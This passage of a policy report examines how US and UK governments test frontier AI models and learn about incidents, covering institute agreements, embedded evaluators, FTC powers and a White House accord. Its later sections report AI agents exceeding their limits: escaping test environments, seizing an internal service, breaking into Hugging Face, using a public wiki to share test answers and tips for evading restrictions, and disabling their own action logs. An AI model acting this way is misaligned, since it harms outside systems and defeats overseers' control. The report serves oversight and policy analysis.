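CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements were to give it access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five, not including Meta.

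The US government has described these agreements but, as far as is publicly known, hasn't published them. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release, and they allow testing on classified systems. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security, so a worrying result can quickly reach officials outside the Commerce Department. The description doesn't specify how long testers get, which versions of a model they receive, or what happens if a company launches a model without submitting it for testing.

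The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with three developers: Anthropic in February 2025, according to UKTN (2025), OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. DIGIT describes Anthropic's as voluntary, and memoranda of this kind normally create no legal obligations. Testing is only a small part of them. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, which the UK government has published, scientists are to get priority access to the company's research models, and the company is to share more technical information with UK AISI. A separate research agreement covers joint studies, for example on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

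ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reported in April 2026 that UK AISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The detailed terms of these agreements don't seem to be public.

Seeking both security cooperation and investment from the same company may weaken the government's position. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was expected to expand its London office and explore investments in the government's planned AI Growth Zones. A minister who hopes for a data centre has a reason not to complain publicly if OpenAI sends a model late for testing.

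### What the institutes have tested in 2026

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST reports that developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Through voluntary testing, the institutes have already received some of what the AI Office could demand under Article 92.

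Developers have given some outside testers of frontier models no access before release, some less than a week, and others more than 20 business days. A few days is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones for an ability the testers didn't expect.

UK AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how useful voluntary access can be. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the evaluation showed the model could exploit security weaknesses. She also said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. EU officials had no access to Mythos at that point.

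UK AISI gives models from different companies the same tests, so it can compare them more easily than a developer testing its own model can. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an average pass rate of 68.6 percent, against 48.6 percent for its Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4 percent, against 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The British government could therefore see that both companies had gained about 20 percentage points, without relying on either company's figures.

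The UK AI Security Institute tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does without being asked. It reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests turned off, so these rates don't show what customers would see. They may be a better guide to how the model would behave inside OpenAI, where staff sometimes use models with fewer safeguards.

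OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before UK AISI published this result. The institute could not have delayed the launch, regardless of what it found or when.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A law could give testers more access and time, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

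### What the company decides

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, several large companies agreed to voluntary testing. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers hadn't given the British institute access to models before release. Access has improved a great deal since, but the institute still has no remedy if developers withhold it again.

Timing can limit what a test achieves. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. This helped CAISI understand how the product worked, but it did its security testing on the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them, but customers had already been using the product.

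An institute does not need a company's consent to test a model whose weights are public. In 2025, CAISI downloaded and evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Institutes can also test any model on sale as ordinary customers, with the safeguards on. They therefore depend most on companies' cooperation to test unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

Another government can also interfere with testing. As written, the Trump administration's temporary ban on giving Mythos to foreign nationals would have covered UK AISI's staff, though it is unclear whether it was applied to them. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to hand over models, but the US government could still forbid them to do so.

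The institutes can also give developers reasons to limit access. In one of UK AISI's own hacking evaluations, an agent acted outside its permitted scope and left material on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. The institute worked with GitHub to remove it and notify the affected users, according to SecurityBrief UK. The institute then restricted internet access during tests and added real-time monitoring. A company asked to send its most capable hacking model with the safeguards off could reasonably ask whether the testers can contain it.

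### The case for keeping it voluntary

Cooperation has produced fixes as well as reports. The UK AI Security Institute says that its tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. Testers find these more easily when the developer's engineers explain how the safeguards work, and engineers may be more willing to do that for testers who can't fine their employer.

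The institutes also started earlier than any regulator. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, before OpenAI had any duties under the EU AI Act and more than a year and a half before the AI Office could demand access to a model. Their staff have spent that time learning to test frontier models, experience that few regulators have.

This is a good argument for having a testing institute that isn't a regulator, but a weaker one against a legal power to obtain models. A government could give an institute the right to receive every frontier model before release and leave fines to another body, and the engineers would still have good reasons to be helpful. The power would also cover the developers with the most to hide, who are the least likely to volunteer. It might reduce goodwill, but it is hard to estimate by how much because no government has tried this with frontier AI.

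### Staff and money

Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 budget. By 2025, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many people as the AI Office's evaluation unit had when the Office's powers took effect. The AI Office has the legal power to test models, but UK AISI, Europe's largest team of government testers, does not.

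CAISI partly makes up for its small budget by drawing on experts from other agencies. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also made it industry's main contact in the US government for testing and best practice in commercial AI. The companies covered by its five agreements each release several models a year, so its staff must choose which models to examine closely.

### What British regulators can demand

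Britain has no frontier AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Developers therefore have no general duty to tell the British government that a powerful model exists, assess its risks or report incidents involving it. Existing regulators can demand information, sometimes with stronger powers than the EU's AI Office has, but only for their own regulatory purposes.

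| Regulator | What it can demand | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | Documents, answers, interviews, and inspection of premises and systems | The matter must concern personal data |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Information, demonstrations of algorithms, reports by outside experts, and audits | Online platforms and search services, including some chatbots |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Documents and answers; also tests and demonstrations by companies it has designated as having strategic market status | Competition and consumer protection |

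The data protection regulator could probably learn quite a lot about a model, because training data almost always contains personal data. It could ask where the data came from, how the company filtered it and whether the model repeats it, but it could not use these powers to find out whether the model helps people make weapons. The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025 but left out the Gemini assistant, so even the CMA's power to order tests did not then cover Google's best-known AI product.

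Britain has an advantage over most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Parliament gave a British regulator inspection powers, officials could visit the main offices of at least one frontier developer and question its researchers there. The EU's AI Office can't do this with any of the large American developers.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. These evaluators are private organisations, so governments will depend on what they publish.

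The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture gets direct funding from Anthropic and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

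Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. This is a real difficulty, since details of how a company trained a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging its risks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

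### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

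Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Under SB 53, by contrast, only the company comments on its redactions.

These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

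Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. This is the closest any frontier developer has come to accepting a permanent outside presence. Still, Anthropic chose METR as the evaluator, wrote the tiers and could end the arrangement. METR's best protection is probably the embarrassment that ending it would cause Anthropic.

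### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's arrangements took longer and began badly. In October it fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, the firings will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

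On 16 November the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
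- **Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than an institute gets from an ordinary pre-release test, but clearly less than employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, but OpenAI agreed to a study of one training run and a second assessment whose scope was still under negotiation.

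The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo's team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees show evaluators what they are missing, and that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

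| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Approved employees; others only once OpenAI is involved |
| Company's control over publication | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information; control over the use of staff conversations |

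Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has less freedom because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

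Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no assessment can be independent while OpenAI decides much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The article also cites the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. A four-month stay should help, though six people could still struggle to read the records of a company's internal agents.

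In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but finds that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Auditors in Illinois will have to check this from 2028.

### What had reached governments by December

By early December METR was working inside Anthropic and investigating the incidents in which Claude models had left their test environments. Apollo's four months will end around mid-March 2027 if they began with the announcement. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

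Neither company's announcement promises governments the evaluators' unredacted findings, so British and American officials will read the same public report as everyone else unless the company chooses to share more. The AI Office is in a better position because it receives model reports that cover outside evaluators' findings and could request the findings themselves under Article 91, though a company might dispute this for an internal model.

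## United States: federal investigative powers not written for AI

No federal statute requires frontier developers to tell the US government what their models can do, how they use them internally, or when something goes wrong. CAISI tests models only with the developer's consent, so a federal official who wants to compel an answer must use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as protecting consumers. The government briefly had a reporting requirement for AI, based on a Korean War-era law.

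### The reporting requirement of 2023

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about what companies can produce. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden used it in an executive order on AI. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the state laws now use, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about:

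- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from theft and sabotage;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of adversarial tests, including whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or exploit software flaws.

Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. Commerce ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on training they planned for the next six months and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days.

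Unlike Cal OES, officials under the rule would have learned about models before they existed, including models the company never meant to sell, and could have asked follow-up questions. The Act's maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, but it also allows up to a year in prison, which would probably worry executives more.

Some Republicans objected that Congress had passed the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that Biden was using it to regulate software. No court settled the question. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. Commerce never finalised its rule. Revoking the order did not change the Act, so a president could restore the requirement without new legislation, provided that Congress keeps renewing this part of the Act.

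### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows it to order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer written questions, about their business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC can do this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships, and it published its findings a year later.

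On paper, section 6(b) is the closest thing to a standing federal reporting power over frontier developers. The FTC could order each of them to report every year on how it uses its models internally. An order to ten or more companies normally needs clearance from the White House budget office, but there are few enough frontier developers that the FTC could stay below that number.

The FTC's other main tool is the civil investigative demand, a subpoena for investigating possible violations. It can compel documents, physical items, written answers and sworn testimony, so the agency can obtain internal emails and test logs as well as answers drafted by a company's lawyers. It doesn't let officials enter a company's premises, and it probably doesn't let them run their own tests on a model.

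A company that objects to a demand usually has 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. Because these petitions normally become public, most companies negotiate with FTC staff instead. If a company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do so if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. The fine for ignoring a 6(b) order is several hundred dollars a day, so a large developer would worry more about a court order. It could still delay complying for months by making the FTC go to court.

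The FTC's mandate limits these tools more than its procedures do, because it covers only unfair or deceptive practices and unfair competition. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In the earlier example, the model that switched off a log of its own actions was unreleased and no customer had used it, so the FTC would struggle to show an injury to consumers. It would have a better case if the company had told customers that it monitored all its models constantly, because a false claim can be deceptive even if nobody was hurt.

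A 6(b) order gives the FTC more latitude, but a developer could argue that questions about biological weapons have nothing to do with consumers or competition. Courts have generally deferred to the FTC on such objections, but the agency is unlikely to start a dispute over this one while it has easier consumer cases to pursue.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

News that the FTC was investigating the companies broke on 30 September 2026, a day after their executives signed the accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. According to a source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with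 marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. It could also treat poor containment as an unfair practice, though that case is harder to make. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* cites a precedent in the FTC's past action against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. But the victims of the summer's incidents were mostly organisations whose computers the agents attacked, and it isn't clear that they count as consumers of OpenAI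 or Anthropic.

As far as is publicly known, the FTC had filed no complaint and reached no settlement by early December. Whatever it has learned will probably stay inside the agency for some time. The FTC can share material from its demands with other law enforcement agencies for law enforcement purposes, but CAISI, which tests models for the government, isn't one, so it probably can't read the files without the companies' consent.

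### Congress

Congressional committees can ask about almost anything on which Congress could legislate, including internal models as well as products on sale, and they don't need to suspect a violation. Most inquiries begin with a letter from a member, which has no legal force. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. As far as is publicly known, he had published no findings by early December.

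If a company ignores a letter, a committee can issue a subpoena for documents or testimony. In the Senate, the committee's chair often needs either a committee vote or the agreement of its senior member from the other party. Trade secrecy is no defence against a congressional subpoena, and committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, which the FTC must respect. A committee can also publish what it receives. Congress could therefore obtain documents that no other federal body could easily get, such as a lawyer's advice on whether to report an incident.

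Enforcement is slow, however. The Senate can ask a federal court to order compliance, or either chamber can refer a refusal to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Committees also have few staff who could make sense of a model's training records, and a subpoena probably could not force a company to let a committee test a model.

Testimony is also limited because witnesses can forget, or say they have. When Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, testified before Congress in late 2026, he mostly said he didn't know or recall, according to reports relayed by thezvi in *AI #197*. Lying to Congress is a crime, but it is very hard to prove that someone remembers more than he admits.

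### Prosecutors and investors

Federal prosecutors have the strongest investigative powers. A grand jury can subpoena a company's records on little more than suspicion, and a judge who finds probable cause can let FBI agents search its offices. The AI Office can't conduct such searches in California. But the law against hacking mostly punishes people who intend to break into a computer, and an engineer whose test agent escaped may not have intended a break-in. Grand jury secrecy also keeps most of the evidence from safety officials.

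The Justice Department formed a task force on AI in the autumn. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it aims to coordinate investigations and protect American AI from foreign actors, criminal groups and companies engaged in unlawful conduct. None of the aims Bracewell lists gives prosecutors a new way to get information from developers.

Securities law can make some incidents public. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, although the Attorney General can allow a delay for national security. Theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely be material, even if it injured nobody and so fell outside SB 53. An incident in which an agent escaped and damaged only someone else's computers might not be. Alphabet and Meta already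 have this duty. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October and will have the same duty once its shares trade.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from accessing other systems in unintended ways;
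2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The government receives no information under the accord. In the text quoted by The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the reports go to the board committee, and no public official has a right to see them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it isn't legally binding, puts no agency in charge of compliance, sets no standard for an auditor's independence, and doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

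The companies have since agreed to some dates. After they met administration officials on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. Meetings with officials let the government ask questions, though the companies can choose what to answer.

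The accord could still help the government indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that public commitments might let the FTC punish companies that break them. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier when the company sells a chatbot than when it sells chips. The accord will also produce audit reports and committee minutes, which the FTC or Congress could later demand. Some companies may therefore have their lawyers commission the audits to try to keep them privileged.

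### Telling companies to report incidents

On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy such incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

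The announcement probably has no legal force. Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) reports that the task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but gave no penalty or means of enforcement. A White House body needs a statute to impose a legal duty on private companies, and the Defense Production Act would be the obvious candidate. Clayton seemed less definite a week later. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. The task force's charter also treats a legal duty to notify the government as something to examine, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

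Companies may comply anyway, since the administration can put pressure on them in other ways. Anthropic, for example, lost permission to give foreigners access to Mythos. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting system. The task force has 120 days to finish its work, or until about 12 February 2027 if the period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October. It didn't discuss new laws or rules at that day's meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

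Federal agencies have at least defined what companies should report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, the NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), lists ten voluntary practices for developers, including notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. It also covers near-misses. This is much broader than California's definition, under which a developer's loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The incident in which a model switched off its log would probably qualify, but the developer would be free not to report it.

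Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force makes this problem worse because Ferguson, whose agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs. Aviation has a better arrangement, in which NASA, which can't punish pilots, collects their near-miss reports and removes the names before the aviation regulator sees them.

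Developers sometimes volunteer important findings. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, NSA and CISA revealed that US companies had told them of AI discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies assessed the findings with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The companies had good reasons to come forward, because the flaw was in other people's systems and they needed the government's help to get those systems upgraded. Companies have far less reason to report their own failures.

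### Could Washington override the state laws?

Only Congress, or an agency acting under a statute, can displace a state law, but a president can start the process with an executive order. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules. The task force has since taken over the litigation work. The FCC had adopted no such standard by early December, as far as is publicly known, and its authority over AI models is questionable.

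Because no federal rule conflicts with SB 53, the Justice Department would have to challenge it on other grounds, such as that it burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak. The law seems hard to challenge because it mostly requires developers to describe their own practices, though a court protective of corporate speech might be receptive to arguments against its ban on misleading statements and its requirement to publish a framework.

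Congress could settle the matter, and some developers want it to. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. This is a strong argument for sending the filings to the federal government, since Cal OES has none of these. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Late in the autumn, Amodei published a new essay listing what he thinks legislation should contain.

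As far as is publicly known, Congress had not passed a law by early December that creates reporting duties for frontier developers or overrides the states' rules. Officials' access to information would depend more on the details of any bill than on whether it overrides the states. If Congress copied the state laws and gave the filings to an agency that could demand the underlying documents, the government would learn more than it does now. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their requirements, Cal OES would lose its summaries and incident reports, and Illinois would lose its audits before the first one had begun.

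## What governments learned from the incidents of 2026

Governments learned most of what they knew about frontier AI accidents in 2026 because someone chose to tell them. Between April and July, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered or misused other organisations' systems, and Google had an incident in May. Some officials heard within about a day of the company realising what had happened, but in another case the report came almost three months after the event. The European Commission couldn't compel answers until 2 August, and SB 53 leaves out most events that injure nobody. These cases therefore mainly test the reporting duties and the companies' willingness to go beyond them.

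### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so the first officials to hear about the attack probably heard from the victim. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

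Nearly all the earlier dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent reaches the internet against the rules and uses a message board that agents had improvised | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking evaluation, which on-call staff allow to continue | OpenAI's responders |
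| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI's responders; the software's maker a day later |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | Law enforcement and the public, but not who was responsible |
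| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | The Commission shortly before, then everyone |

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Three days earlier, it had asked the platform, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. But some OpenAI staff had known for almost eight weeks that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's report as admitting that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

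The discovery of 5 July matters most for regulators. OpenAI took the compromised service offline that day, told the service's maker about the weakness on 6 July, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Four days later agents were inside Hugging Face. Software companies customarily report flaws to each other, but OpenAI had no similar custom of telling a government that its agents had taken over part of its own network, and no clear legal duty to do so.

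If OpenAI had treated that discovery as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, its first report would have been due within five days, by 10 July, the day before the attack began. A report wouldn't have stopped the attack, since the AI Office couldn't yet give orders, but it would have given officials a reason to ask why the evaluations were running again. However, the company could have argued that a breach of its own systems with no outside victim wasn't serious.

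The right people at OpenAI also may not have known enough to report anything. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognise the significance of the agents' message board in early July. A legal deadline that starts when "the developer" learns of something is hard to apply to a company where one team has seen the evidence and another decides whether to report it.

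OpenAI moved quickly once it had made the connection. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before going public. OpenAI would therefore have told them within about a day of making the connection. It stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, a week before the Commission gained the power to request such a step.

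In the attack, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling to customers, played a smaller part. Both models ran in the test without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

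OpenAI also commissioned METR and Redwood Research to review its agents' behaviour, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period covers the attack but not the warnings of May and June, for which the public depends on OpenAI's own reconstruction.

### A German wiki and a software registry

Outside researchers revealed two other OpenAI incidents. From 11 May to 2 July, agents used DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone could edit, to exchange answers to test questions and tips for getting round their restrictions. Some also probed the site for security flaws. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

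The researchers published their findings on 4 September, more than two months after the activity ended, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that none of the monitoring caught the agents, although Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company commented publicly.

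It is less certain when the Commission found out, or even whether it received a formal report. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and an AFP story in The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), both took him to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki.

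Reuters and AFP are more likely to be right, because Regnier was answering questions about that incident. However, he does not name the wiki in any published quote, so he could have meant the report on Hugging Face. He also declined to say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it after 4 September, officials learned about the incident from the researchers, as the public did.

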